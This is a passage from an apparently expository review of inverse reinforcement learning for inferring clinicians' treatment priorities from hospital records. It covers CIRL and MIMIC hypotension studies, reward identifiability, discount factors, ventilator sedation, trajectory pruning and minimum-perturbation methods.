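| Adversarial, curves | Current measurements | −0.93 | 1.67 |
| Adversarial, curves | What-if outcomes | −0.89 | 1.68 |
| Expert | | −0.88 | 1.71 |

When the true reward was curved, using curves in the model accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Using what-if outcomes instead of current measurements added only 0.04 to the score, but it brought the inferred curves closer to the true ones, and only the what-if version gave the highest reward to a middling glucose level. When the true reward was linear, curves did only slightly worse than straight lines. The test with the curved reward favoured the winning model, because the true reward was a sum of curves, exactly the form that model assumes.

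Even when the true reward was linear and the effects of treatment were known exactly, the straight-line model gave glucose the wrong sign at a discount factor of 0.5. Its policy still scored 0.343, against the expert's 0.345. So a reward weight can have the wrong sign even when the resulting policy is nearly perfect.

### Opposite rewards with the same accuracy

For the hospital test, Chang and colleagues used 9,404 MIMIC-III stays of adults who had at least two treatments in their first 72 hours of intensive care. They divided the stays into two-hour steps and sorted fluids and vasopressors into four levels each. The linear model in this test was the straight-line version of their own method, not CIRL, which they ran only in the simulator. The hospital results therefore bear on linear rewards in general but don't test CIRL directly.

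The straight-line version matched 74.8% of the clinicians' decisions and the curved version matched 74.7%, but the two rewards were very different:

| Measurement | Curved reward | Straight-line reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Rises above 65, falls above 100 | Rises slightly |
| Lactate | Drops above 2 | Higher is better |
| Consciousness score (3 is a deep coma, 15 is fully alert) | Higher is better | Lower is better |
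| Potassium | Much lower when potassium is high | Higher is better |

The straight-line reward is higher when patients are less conscious. Chang and colleagues report that it runs in the wrong direction for 10 of the 16 measurements they plotted. Some of these, such as potassium, have a safe range and therefore no single right direction. Even so, choosing each direction at random would have got only about eight wrong.

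The best support for the curved reward comes from mean arterial pressure and lactate, where it broadly agrees with a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. For most other measurements, Chang and colleagues compared the curves with published normal ranges, some from consumer health websites, and these comparisons are weaker. Their range for potassium starts at 2.5 millimoles per litre, which doctors would consider a dangerous deficiency. Their range for urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is 2.1 to 8.5, and they count a sharp drop in the curve near 8 as a match. But those limits appear to be in millimoles per litre, while MIMIC-III records urea nitrogen in milligrams per decilitre, where normal values run from about 6 to 24. If so, the drop is near the bottom of the normal range and does not match the upper limit.

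Chang and colleagues also acknowledge errors in the curves. The reward stays high at a systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) of around 200, at a heart rate of 20, and when blood oxygen is too low. They attribute the error at high pressure to their tree-based curves, which tend to stay flat at the ends. The discriminator may also contribute, because it compares real measurements recorded after the clinicians' treatments with predicted measurements for the generator's treatments. Predictions usually vary less than real measurements, so extreme values will appear mostly in the clinicians' steps, and the discriminator may learn to reward them.

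### Why a straight line can reverse a sign

Chang and colleagues think the straight-line model reversed signs because many measurements are correlated. When the model can't fit a curve in one measurement, it compensates by changing the sign of another. Suppose the doctors' true reward depends only on mean arterial pressure, and three patients have these values:

| Mean pressure | Systolic pressure | True reward |
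|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | −1 |
| 70 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 140 | 0 |

The true reward stops rising at 70, so no straight line in mean pressure alone can reproduce it. A linear reward that uses both pressures can:

R = 0.1 × mean pressure − 0.05 × systolic pressure − 2

This gives exactly −1, 0 and 0. The weight on systolic pressure is negative only to cancel the continued rise of the mean-pressure term above 70. But someone who read the weights separately would conclude that doctors treating hypotension want to lower systolic pressure.

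The hospital data had an even more direct source of confusion, because the model included systolic pressure, diastolic pressure (the lowest pressure between beats) and mean arterial pressure. Mean pressure is roughly one-third of the systolic plus two-thirds of the diastolic, so adding 3 to its weight while subtracting 1 from the systolic weight and 2 from the diastolic weight would leave every patient's reward almost unchanged. An analyst therefore has to interpret the three weights together. Using curves doesn't remove this problem, because curves for correlated measurements can offset one another in the same way.

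Chang and colleagues didn't test their explanation, and it can't account for everything, since glucose had the wrong sign in the simulation even when the true reward was linear. A simple check would be to refit the straight-line model with only one measurement from each correlated group. If lactate and consciousness then had the expected signs, correlation would be the likely cause.

### What action-matching accuracy measures

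The treatments each policy chose help explain the near tie in accuracy. The straight-line policy gave only fluids and never vasopressors, the other treatment under study, so it could match the clinicians only when they gave no vasopressor. Such decisions must make up about three-quarters of the records or more, and a method can score well while getting all the others wrong. The curved policy used both treatments, but more often and at higher doses than the clinicians did. Chang and colleagues suggest that their outcome model may predict a change only at higher doses. If so, the model understates the effect of ordinary doses, which would distort the inferred reward as well as the policy.

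Removing the behaviour-cloning penalty cut the curved model's accuracy from 74.7% to 12.9%, while removing any one of three other training aids changed it by at most 0.3 points. Choosing at random among the 16 dose combinations would score about 6%. With the penalty, the form of the reward hardly affected accuracy. Plain imitation and all six IRL versions scored between 72.0% and 74.8%.

Chang and colleagues point out that a policy can reach good accuracy from the cloning penalty and early stopping alone. They add that the test covers only situations that arose under the clinicians' decisions. A policy that matches 75% of those decisions might make a serious mistake in the first few hours, leaving patients in a condition that the test never includes.

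Accuracy is useful as a minimum requirement, since a reward whose best policy matched only 20% of decisions would explain very little. CIRL's 83.4% on antibiotics is somewhat more informative than these scores because CIRL doesn't start from an imitation policy. But two rewards can differ on whether a coma is desirable and still get the same score, so an analyst has to examine the reward itself.

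### Choosing the ranges in advance

A simpler way to handle safe ranges is to transform the outcomes before weighting them, as Bica and colleagues suggest. For mean arterial pressure, an analyst could use the number of mm Hg below 65 and the number above 100 as two features. A pressure of 55 gives (10, 0), a pressure of 80 gives (0, 0) and a pressure of 110 gives (0, 10). The reward is linear in these features, so CIRL's algorithm still applies. Comparing the two weights shows how much worse the doctors consider low pressure than high pressure.

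This is probably the better choice when doctors agree on the range, because two weights are easier to estimate and compare than a whole curve, but the analyst has to know the range beforehand. The 2026 international sepsis guidelines recommend a lower target of 60 to 65 mm Hg for older patients, according to CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship*. If a hospital's doctors accept 60 in older patients and the analyst sets the limit at 65, CIRL will tend to underestimate how much they care about dangerously low pressure. A learned curve could reveal the lower limit, but Chang and colleagues left age out of their reward, so an analyst would have to fit older patients separately.

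Language models can now propose the ranges. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, gave summary statistics from patient records to a language model and had it choose the important measurements and write a reward function as code. In their sepsis example, mean arterial pressure scores highest at 75 mm Hg and heart rate at 85 beats per minute, and both scores fall along a bell curve on either side. The reward is the improvement in the patient's combined score from one step to the next, minus a penalty for higher doses. Neither hypotension study included a dose penalty, although Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that doctors keep vasopressor doses low to avoid harm.

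A reward like this is easy to read, but the model's choices can be wrong. In the sepsis example, pressures of 57 and 93 get the same score, about 0.61 out of 1. According to Chen and colleagues' estimates, the odds of death at 57 are about 2.6 times the odds at 70, while the odds at 93 are only about 12% higher than at 82. Xu and colleagues' evidence for their rewards is also partly circular. They trained treatment policies on these rewards and scored the policies with a reward that another language model wrote, so a high score may mean only that the two models' rewards favor similar care.

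In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to rate the course of each patient's illness from 1 to 5, based on the discharge summary. A neural network then learns a reward that gives higher totals to patients with better ratings. The summaries contain doctors' accounts of complications and recovery, much of which is missing from the measurements. But the researchers made a value judgement in advance by writing a rating scale that ranks any survival above any death.

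Neither of these methods infers priorities from treatment decisions. If a cautious hospital and an aggressive one had similar patients, a language model would write much the same reward for both. It could still help with CIRL by suggesting safe ranges for the features, but the weights would be inferred from the doctors' decisions.

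## Why the same decisions fit many rewards

Doctors' decisions may not determine the reward's weights, even when the records are complete, the outcome predictions are correct and the reward has the right form. An example with two patients shows why, if we treat each decision as a single step with no later consequences.

| Patient | Treatment lowers the tumour score by | Treatment adds side effects of | Doctor's decision |
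|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.10 | Treat |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.20 | Wait |

Both reward weights are negative, so let T and S be the sizes of the weights on the tumour and on side effects. Treating the first patient is better if 0.20 × T is more than 0.10 × S, that is, if T is more than half of S. Waiting is better for the second patient if 0.10 × T is less than 0.20 × S, that is, if T is less than twice S. Any ratio of T to S between 0.5 and 2 therefore fits both decisions. An "aggressive" doctor with T = 0.6 and S = 0.4 would treat the first patient and not the second, and so would a "cautious" doctor with T = 0.4 and S = 0.6.

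The analyst needs a patient the two doctors would disagree about, rather than a thousand more patients like these two. If treatment would lower a patient's tumour score by 0.15 and add 0.15 of side effects, for example, the aggressive doctor would treat and the cautious one would wait. Whether the records contain such patients depends on who comes to the hospital, so even a large database may have very few.

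Max-margin IRL still gives a single answer, because in this example the margin is widest at weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Choosing the widest margin is a reasonable way to break the tie, but weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit the records equally well.

### Rewards that more patients cannot separate

Other ambiguities remain no matter how varied the patients are. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) begins with two extreme cases. A reward of zero everywhere fits any records because it makes all decisions equally good. A reward that is positive for whatever the doctor did and zero for everything else also fits any records. Max-margin methods avoid the all-zero reward because it gives the doctor's policy no advantage over any other. CIRL excludes most rewards of the second kind because its reward depends only on predicted outcomes.

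Rescaling all the weights leaves the decisions unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward does too, but only if treatment never ends or always lasts equally long. If records stop at death or discharge, a bonus for every visit favours decisions that make the record longer.

*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, is a less obvious change. An analyst picks any score Φ for the patient's condition and adds this amount to each reward:

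γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Shaping adds each state's score when the patient reaches that state and subtracts it at the next step. With discounting, the two amounts cancel exactly, leaving only the starting state's score, which no treatment can change. Riachi and colleagues describe shaping as a way for designers to give a learning algorithm earlier feedback when the real goal is survival, without changing the best policy. Because the best policy stays the same, different goals look alike to an analyst trying to infer them.

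For example, suppose an analyst gives CIRL both the tumour's size and its growth since the last visit as outcomes, with a discount factor of 0.9. Growth is the current size minus the previous size, so each size adds to the growth penalty at one visit and reduces it at the next. Discounting makes the reduction nine-tenths as large as the addition, so the total penalty per unit of tumour is the weight on size plus a tenth of the weight on growth.

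| Weight on size | Weight on growth | Total penalty per unit of tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

All three rewards lead to the same decisions if treatment has no fixed end and the weight on side effects stays the same. Yet the first reward suggests that doctors care only about size, while the last suggests that they care only about growth.

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that fits a given policy when doctors choose by the *softmax rule*, the exponential rule for variable choices described earlier. Each such reward has the form

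R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the average of v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the doctor chooses action a in state s, λ measures how random the doctor's choices are, and s′ is the next state. The function v can assign any number to each state, and every choice of v gives another reward that fits perfectly. With 100 patient states and two possible actions, there are 200 reward values to find. The doctor's policy supplies only 100 numbers, the chance of treatment in each state, so 100 remain free even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how patients respond.

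Suppose a doctor treats seven in ten similar patients. With v set to zero and λ = 1, the reward is log 0.7 = −0.36 for treating and log 0.3 = −1.20 for waiting. These rewards reproduce the doctor's choices exactly, but they only restate how often the doctor treats, without explaining why.

### The discount factor

The formula also takes the discount factor γ as given, as CIRL does. Suppose treatment causes side effects of 0.3 at the next visit only, and leaves the tumour 0.1 smaller at that visit and every later one. If doctors treat half of such patients, the discounted benefit and the cost should be about equal in their eyes. The weights that make them equal depend heavily on γ:

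| Discount factor | Discounted reduction in tumour | Weight on tumour | Weight on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

An analyst who chose 0.5 would conclude that these doctors put the tumour first, while one who chose 0.99 would conclude that they hardly care about it.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied experts who share a reward but look ahead by different, unknown amounts. In their clinical example, taking patients off ventilators, they interpret more aggressive practice as a sign of a lower discount factor. An analyst using CIRL with one discount factor for everyone would attribute this difference in practice to the reward weights.

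Yao and colleagues proved that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces all the experts' policies or exactly one does, apart from an added constant, and that one may be wrong. Finding no reward is better because the analyst at least learns that something is wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so it may be possible in practice to infer both the reward and the discount factors. But this relies on the experts having the same goals.

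### What a weight of 0.6 refers to

Because weights depend on units, analysts can publish very different weights for the same trade-off. Suppose a doctor will accept one more point on a ten-point side-effect scale for every 5 cubic centimetres (cm³) of tumour removed. An analyst could report this in several ways, with the sizes of the weights adding up to 1:

| Scale for the tumour | Scale for side effects | Weight on tumour | Weight on side effects |
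|---|---|---|---|
| cm³ | Points | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0 to 1, covering 0–100 cm³ | 0 to 1, covering 0–10 points | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 1, covering 0–30 cm³ | 0 to 1, covering 0–10 points | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The last two rows could easily come from two hospitals with identical priorities. If each hospital's analyst scales tumour volume by the largest tumour in its own records, the hospital that sees more advanced cancers will appear to care more about tumours. Analysts should therefore use the same scale for both hospitals, and preferably report the trade-off itself, here 5 cm³ per point. A clinician can judge whether that number is sensible, which is hard to do with a weight of 0.67.

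### Ventilators and sedation

Yu, Liu and Zhao's *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2019) gives a clinical example of very different weights that fit about equally well. The study used 707 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III in which ventilated patients received the sedative propofol. The model's action at each ten-minute step set whether the patient was on the ventilator and which of four levels of propofol to give.

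Yu and colleagues first tried the max-margin approach of Abbeel and Ng, but it did not converge. They attributed this to features that depend on how long patients stay and how often they go on and off the ventilator, which vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decisions. CIRL's feature expectations also depend on the length of the record, so it could have the same problem.

They then used *Bayesian IRL*, which starts with a probability for every set of reward weights and raises the probability of the sets that make the recorded decisions likely. The reward had seven terms, based on guidance from clinicians at another hospital. In the comparison policy, every term had a weight of 0.14.

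| Term in the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within a safe range | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it with unsuitable oxygen readings or settings | 0.08 |
| Staying on it | 0.28 |
| Going back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors give priority to keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra time on the ventilator. But the policy with the inferred weights matched 53.9% of the decisions in the test data, compared with 53.5% for the policy with equal weights. This difference is very weak evidence for preferring one set of weights over the other.

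Riachi and colleagues suggest that a large range of weights may give similar policies here because the reward terms are correlated. For example, taking a patient off the ventilator too early disturbs the vital signs and can lead to more hours on the ventilator. A doctor who wants to avoid one problem will usually avoid the other.

They also point out that matching over 99% of ventilator decisions, as both policies do, is uninformative because those decisions are mostly the same. A patient on a ventilator for 24 hours has 144 ten-minute steps and perhaps one change, so a rule that never changed the patient's status would match about 99% of the decisions.

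The records do rule out some weights, since three policies with randomly chosen weights matched only 14% to 24% of decisions. Comparing them with the two better policies raises a question about the largest inferred weight, 0.28, which is for staying on the ventilator. Yu and colleagues describe this term as a penalty, but their printed formula adds it as a bonus. Its weight was lower than the weight for staying off the ventilator in all three poor policies, and at least as high in the two better ones. We would expect this if the term were a bonus, because a low weight would make the policy take patients off too soon. Five policies can't settle the matter, but if the printed formula is right, the weight of 0.28 means the opposite of what Yu and colleagues concluded.

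Bayesian IRL produces a probability for every set of weights, so it could have shown how uncertain the weights were, but Yu and colleagues reported only one set. A range for each weight would have been more useful and might have shown that the records were also consistent with equal priorities.

### What narrows the set

Restricting the form of the reward can narrow the set. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a linear reward is easier to identify when it has fewer features. Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which one softmax expert is enough to identify a reward that depends on the patient's state but not directly on the action. The actions must change the patient's future in sufficiently varied ways. CIRL's reward is close to this form, because a treatment affects it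 only through the treatment's outcomes. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and the linear rewards for low blood pressure had several weights with the wrong sign.

We can learn more from the same patients with a model of noisy choice, because it uses how often doctors treat them as well as what doctors usually do. Suppose doctors follow the softmax rule with λ = 0.05 for the two kinds of patient from the beginning.

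| Doctor's weights (tumour, side effects) | Treats patients like the first | Treats patients like the second |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (0.6, 0.4) | 83% | 40% |
| Cautious (0.4, 0.6) | 60% | 17% |

Both doctors usually treat the first kind of patient and usually don't treat the second, but the percentages differ enough to tell the doctors apart. The ratio of the weights is now exact, but their overall size is still unknown, because doubling λ along with both weights gives the same percentages. If one hospital's weights all come out twice as large as another's, its doctors may simply be more consistent.

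This extra information depends on why the choices vary. If 83% of doctors always treat patients like the first and 17% never do, the percentage measures disagreement between doctors, and it may be that none of them finds the choice close. A good fit can't rule this out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that for any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, there is a reward that fits. Citing work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, it adds that this reward may not be the person's real one if they don't choose in the way the model assumes.

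Economists often narrow the set by fixing the reward of a *reference action*, such as waiting, at zero in every state. The 2025 paper turns this approach into a simple procedure:

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the doctor's action, and take the logarithm of each probability.
2. Treat these logarithms as rewards, and use regression to estimate the long-run total for each action, assuming that the doctor chooses the reference action from then on.
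3. In each state, subtract the reference action's total from the others.

For the doctor who treats seven in ten similar patients and looks only one visit ahead, this gives waiting a reward of 0 and treatment a reward of about 0.85, the difference we calculated earlier.

In simulations, the procedure recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural-network method, especially when the reference action was rare. With 40 possible actions, its average squared error stayed below 0.5, while the earlier method's rose above 4. However, the simulated reference action had a true reward of zero. A doctor probably considers waiting much worse when a tumour is large, so setting its reward to zero in every state would be wrong. It would also distort the estimated reward for treatment, because treatment changes which states the patient reaches later.

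The procedure also lets the analyst fix the average reward in each state using separate outcome data. This helped in simulation, but the extra data must measure the reward itself. A hospital might have such data on survival or cost, but it has none on how doctors weigh tumour size against nausea.

Some questions don't require a unique reward. The same paper proves that every reward that fits the doctor's softmax policy gives the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the discount factor and patients' responses don't change. An analyst could therefore rank two treatment policies by the doctor's priorities without knowing them. Explaining those priorities is harder because it requires the reward itself.

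### Watching the same goals under different conditions

A change in conditions can also separate rewards that previously led to the same decisions. Suppose a new anti-nausea drug halves the side effects of treatment. For patients like the second, treatment now lowers the tumour score by 0.10 and adds only 0.10 of side effects. The aggressive doctor starts treating these patients, while the cautious one still waits. The two doctors made the same choices before the drug arrived, but records from both periods can distinguish them.

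Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The reward can be identified up to a constant from two softmax experts who share it but have sufficiently different conditions, or different known discount factors. Rolland and colleagues turned "sufficiently different" into a condition an analyst can check. For each action a, the analyst places the tables I − γ₁Tₐ¹ and I − γ₂Tₐ² side by side, where Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² list the chances of moving between states under the two experts' conditions. The analyst then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1.

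In practice, the analyst has to estimate these chances from records, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change the rank. Cao and colleagues note that if the two sets of conditions differ only slightly, the equations have a unique solution in theory, but small errors in the data can change it a lot.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the patient's state changes independently of treatment and of the rest of the state. Age is an example. An analyst could add any penalty for old age to the reward without changing any decision, because no treatment affects a patient's age. This ambiguity matters little for explaining treatment decisions, since the penalty is the same for every treatment and doesn't change the trade-off between tumour and side effects.

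These results require the experts to have the same reward, which is a more serious problem for hospital comparisons. An analyst can't assume that two hospitals have the same priorities in order to find out whether they do. Following the same doctors through a change such as the new anti-nausea drug is a better test, provided their priorities stayed the same.

### Confidence intervals for an inferred reward

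Once the analyst has fixed a reference action and a discount factor, they can ask how much the estimated reward would vary from one sample to another. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) provides confidence intervals for quantities that depend on an inferred reward. Its method estimates the decision-maker's policy with flexible machine learning, then corrects for the bias that errors in such estimates cause.

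They tested the intervals in simulations where they knew the true values of two policies. With 10,000 simulated courses of decisions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 97.0% of runs for one policy and 94.3% for the other. With 2,500 courses, the figures were 93.7% and 90.0%, so the intervals were slightly too narrow.

Van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to patients' decisions, using 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 survey of medical spending in the United States. On each day of an illness, an employed person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The reference action was to work without seeing a doctor. The table shows the estimated reward for staying home without seeing a doctor at the start of an illness.

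| Discount factor | Estimated reward | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

At a discount factor of 0.90, the interval includes zero, so the data don't show whether people preferred staying at home to working. At 0.95 and 0.99, they clearly seem to have preferred it. All three rows use the same survey and the same people. The intervals allow for chance variation in the sample, but not for a wrong discount factor or reference action. An analyst using CIRL would need to give an interval for each weight and also repeat the analysis with several discount factors.

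### Beliefs and limits as well as goals

The analysis so far assumes that the doctor's goals explain every decision. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, argue that this is too restrictive for understanding real people, who may also have mistaken beliefs or limited ability to plan. Suppose the doctor waits with the patient for whom treatment lowers the tumour score by 0.15 and adds 0.15 of side effects. This fits the cautious weights. It also fits the aggressive weights if the doctor thinks treatment will lower the tumour score by only 0.09, because the weighted benefit, 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054, is then less than the weighted harm, 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

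Jarrett and colleagues represent such differences explicitly. Their model of a decision-maker has one rule for turning observations into beliefs about the patient's condition and another for turning beliefs into actions. Its parameters can include the person's goals, discount factor and beliefs about how treatments work. Their main example, *inverse bounded rational control*, adds parameters for how far the person can depart from default actions and prior beliefs. These are meant to capture qualities that a reward function alone does not show, such as flexibility and tolerance for surprise.

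Adding parameters makes the ambiguity worse if the analyst tries to infer them all. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour reveals nothing useful without assumptions about how the person decides. They therefore divide the parameters into those the analyst fixes in advance and those the analyst infers from the data. CIRL fixes the doctor's beliefs at the outcome model's predictions and infers the goals. An analyst could instead take the goals from a department's written policy and infer what its doctors believe about the drug. If both analyses fit the records, asking the doctors how much they expect the drug to shrink a tumour would help decide between them.

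## When a decision looks wrong: clinician error or missing information

Some decisions don't fit the reward that explains the others. Suppose 100 intensive care patients have the same low blood pressure and blood test results in their records, and doctors give 85 of them a vasopressor. The doctors of the other 15 may have made a mistake, or those patients may have declined further life-prolonging treatment and the dataset doesn't include the notes that record this. CIRL averages all 100 patients into the doctors' feature expectations, so the 15 lower the inferred weight on blood pressure in either case.

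Two studies of low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV deal with this ambiguity in opposite ways. Bovenzi and colleagues treat unusual decisions as probable mistakes and remove the patients involved before inferring the reward. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors were nearly always right, and calculate how much information the records would have to be missing for that to be true. Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez co-authored both papers.

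### Removing patients with unusual care

Bovenzi and colleagues used *maximum-entropy IRL*, which assigns a reward to every patient state and models courses of treatment with a higher total reward as more probable. It chooses the rewards so that the predicted courses pass through each state about as often as the real ones did, and otherwise leaves behaviour as random as possible.

The study covered 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis. For each condition, the researchers grouped similar measurements into 200 states, using 14 measurements for hypotension and only five for sepsis. They then applied a procedure that they call *trajectory pruning*:

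1. Infer a reward for each state from all the patients.
2. At every step, compare the reward expected in the next state after the doctor's action with the reward expected after the model's preferred action.
3. Combine these shortfalls into one score per patient, and remove the patients with the worst scores.
4. Infer the rewards again from the patients who remain.

The score for a patient with n steps is

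C = (the product over all steps of e^(r_sel − r_opt))^(1/n)

Here r_sel is the expected reward of the doctor's action and r_opt that of the preferred action. The formula simplifies to e raised to the average difference, so it ranks patients by their average shortfall. A patient with shortfalls of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 over four steps scores 0.90, the same as a patient with one shortfall of 0.4 and three perfect steps. If that shortfall of 0.4 is the only one in a stay of 40 steps, the score is 0.99. One serious mistake in a long stay therefore barely lowers the score, even though a hospital reviewing its care would want to find it.

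The score also covers only the next step, so it penalises treatments that take several hours to work. The list of hypotension treatments contains vasopressors and "bolus epinephrine" but no intravenous fluids. Benac and colleagues' list has a fluid bolus in the same place, so this may be a wording error. If it isn't, a doctor who sensibly started with fluids counts as having done nothing.

Bovenzi and colleagues kept half of the patients in their main analysis, and also tried keeping 20% and 80%. They removed whole stays because they expected a patient whose care included a few visibly poor decisions to have had others that the model missed. But the procedure can't show how often clinicians make mistakes, because the share is fixed in advance and half the patients would be removed whether the unit was excellent or poor.

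### What changed after pruning

In the hypotension data, pruning barely altered the states with the highest rewards. Their average mean arterial pressure went from 68.6 to 68.8 mm Hg. The lowest-reward states changed more, and Bovenzi and colleagues also removed half the patients at random for comparison:

| Average in the lowest-reward states | Change after pruning by score | Change after random removal |
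|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | +0.77 | +0.03 |
| AST, a liver enzyme (units/L) | +1,209 | +25 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | +1.2 | −12.7 |

The new rewards penalise signs of liver damage much more heavily, a change too large to be explained by the smaller sample. The weight on blood pressure, which the treatments are meant to raise, changed more when the researchers removed patients at random. They report only one random removal, so it's hard to say how much of any smaller change is noise.

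The sepsis results are harder to accept. Bovenzi and colleagues describe the best states after pruning as closer to clinical norms, and the average heart rate did fall from 91 to 86. But patients in these states were breathing 100% oxygen on average, up from 97% before pruning. Room air is 21% oxygen, and someone who needs pure oxygen is very ill. The figure could be a by-product of how the researchers filled in missing measurements, but as it stands the reward is high for a state that no doctor would aim for.

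Bovenzi and colleagues found no relation between removal and death in hospital for either condition (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis), though one might expect more deaths among the removed patients if they had received worse care. They answer, fairly, that death is a crude measure of care. A raw comparison also ignores how ill the patients were at the start. Patients with poor scores did tend to end up in states with lower rewards, but this adds little evidence of worse care because those rewards come from the same analysis that marked the decisions as poor.

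### Who would gain from consensus care

Bovenzi and colleagues also asked whether clinicians departed from the consensus more often for some groups of patients. The procedure removed patients at similar rates across race, insurance, language and marital status, except that it removed Hispanic and Latino patients with sepsis more often. The researchers then estimated how much reward each group would gain under the consensus policy.

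For hypotension, the gain was larger for Black patients than for White patients, by 0.0098 (p = 0.026). It was also larger for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, than for those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. Single patients stood to gain more than married, divorced or widowed ones. For sepsis, the researchers found no significant differences between groups. They suggest this is because sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leave less room for bias.

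The paper is inconsistent about these results. Its introduction reports the racial gap for sepsis and a uniform gain for hypotension, while its results and discussion sections report the reverse. A summary table marks the difference by language as significant and the difference by insurance as not significant, but the text reports the opposite. The detailed figures support the version in the results section, but anyone who wants to use the finding should repeat the analysis first.

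The racial gap of 0.0098 is also small, about half of one per cent of the reward range of −1 to 1. It may still reflect worse care for Black patients, as Bovenzi and colleagues suggest, citing earlier research on disparities. But 86% of the hypotension patients were White, so the consensus mostly describes how doctors treated White patients. If another group more often has conditions that the 14 measurements miss, good care for that group will look like a departure from the consensus. Bovenzi and colleagues raise a similar concern about the differences by insurance and marital status, some of which age and disability may explain.

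### When the consensus is wrong

Pruning can distort the inferred priorities when exceptions are justified. In the example from the beginning, doctors treated 85 of 100 patients, which under the softmax rule implies that they value a vasopressor at ln(85/15), or about 1.7, more than no treatment. If pruning removes 12 of the 15 exceptions and no other patients, doctors appear to have treated 85 of 88, and the difference in value rises to ln(85/3), or about 3.3. So if the 15 patients had asked for no more treatment, the second round would nearly double the apparent value of treating and remove most of the evidence that doctors respect such requests.

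The consensus can also be wrong. If 80% of doctors give too much of a drug, pruning removes the patients of the careful 20%, because those doctors depart from the consensus. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that their method is particularly useful when a large share of experts decide badly, but the consensus is least reliable in those cases.

The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have no clear consensus, and that an inaccurate first round could remove the wrong patients. They propose repeating the first round from several random starting points, removing only patients who always score badly, and using more rounds with fewer patients removed in each. This would help with a poor first fit but not with a mistake that most doctors share.

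Earlier research on hospital alerts gives a rough idea of how often an unusual decision is a mistake. *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach* assumes that unusual care may be deliberate and justified. For *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2013), an expert panel reviewed 222 alerts about unusual decisions, drawn from the records of 4,486 patients after heart surgery. The experts agreed with 25% to 66% of the alerts, depending on the type of decision, and the rate was highest for the most unusual decisions. In *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, intensive care physicians reviewed 400 alerts about drugs or laboratory tests that doctors would usually have ordered but had not, and judged 52% of the alerts to be correct.

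So perhaps half of the most striking departures are worth reviewing. Those alerts flagged individual decisions that were statistically extreme, whereas Bovenzi and colleagues removed half of all patients, so real mistakes are probably much less common among the patients they removed.

### Assuming the doctors were right

Benac and colleagues illustrate the opposite approach with a simple case. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is better for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would rate B as the better treatment and count a quarter of the decisions as wrong. It is equally possible that every decision was right and the dataset is missing the reason for choosing A. Benac and colleagues say the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection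 or the doctors more, and they trust the doctors more.

Their method, *minimum-perturbation IRL*, looks for the smallest adjustment to the reward that would make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. Each hospital stay gets its own adjustment:

reward for stay n = shared reward(x, a) + the sum over k of closeness(x, μₖ) × z(n, k, a)

The recorded measurements are x and the treatment is a. Each μₖ is a point in the space of possible measurements, such as "low blood pressure on the second day", and closeness falls from 1 towards 0 as the patient's measurements move away from that point. The number z(n, k, a) raises or lowers the reward for treatment a near μₖ, in stay n only. The size of the perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of the z's in each stay, averaged over stays.

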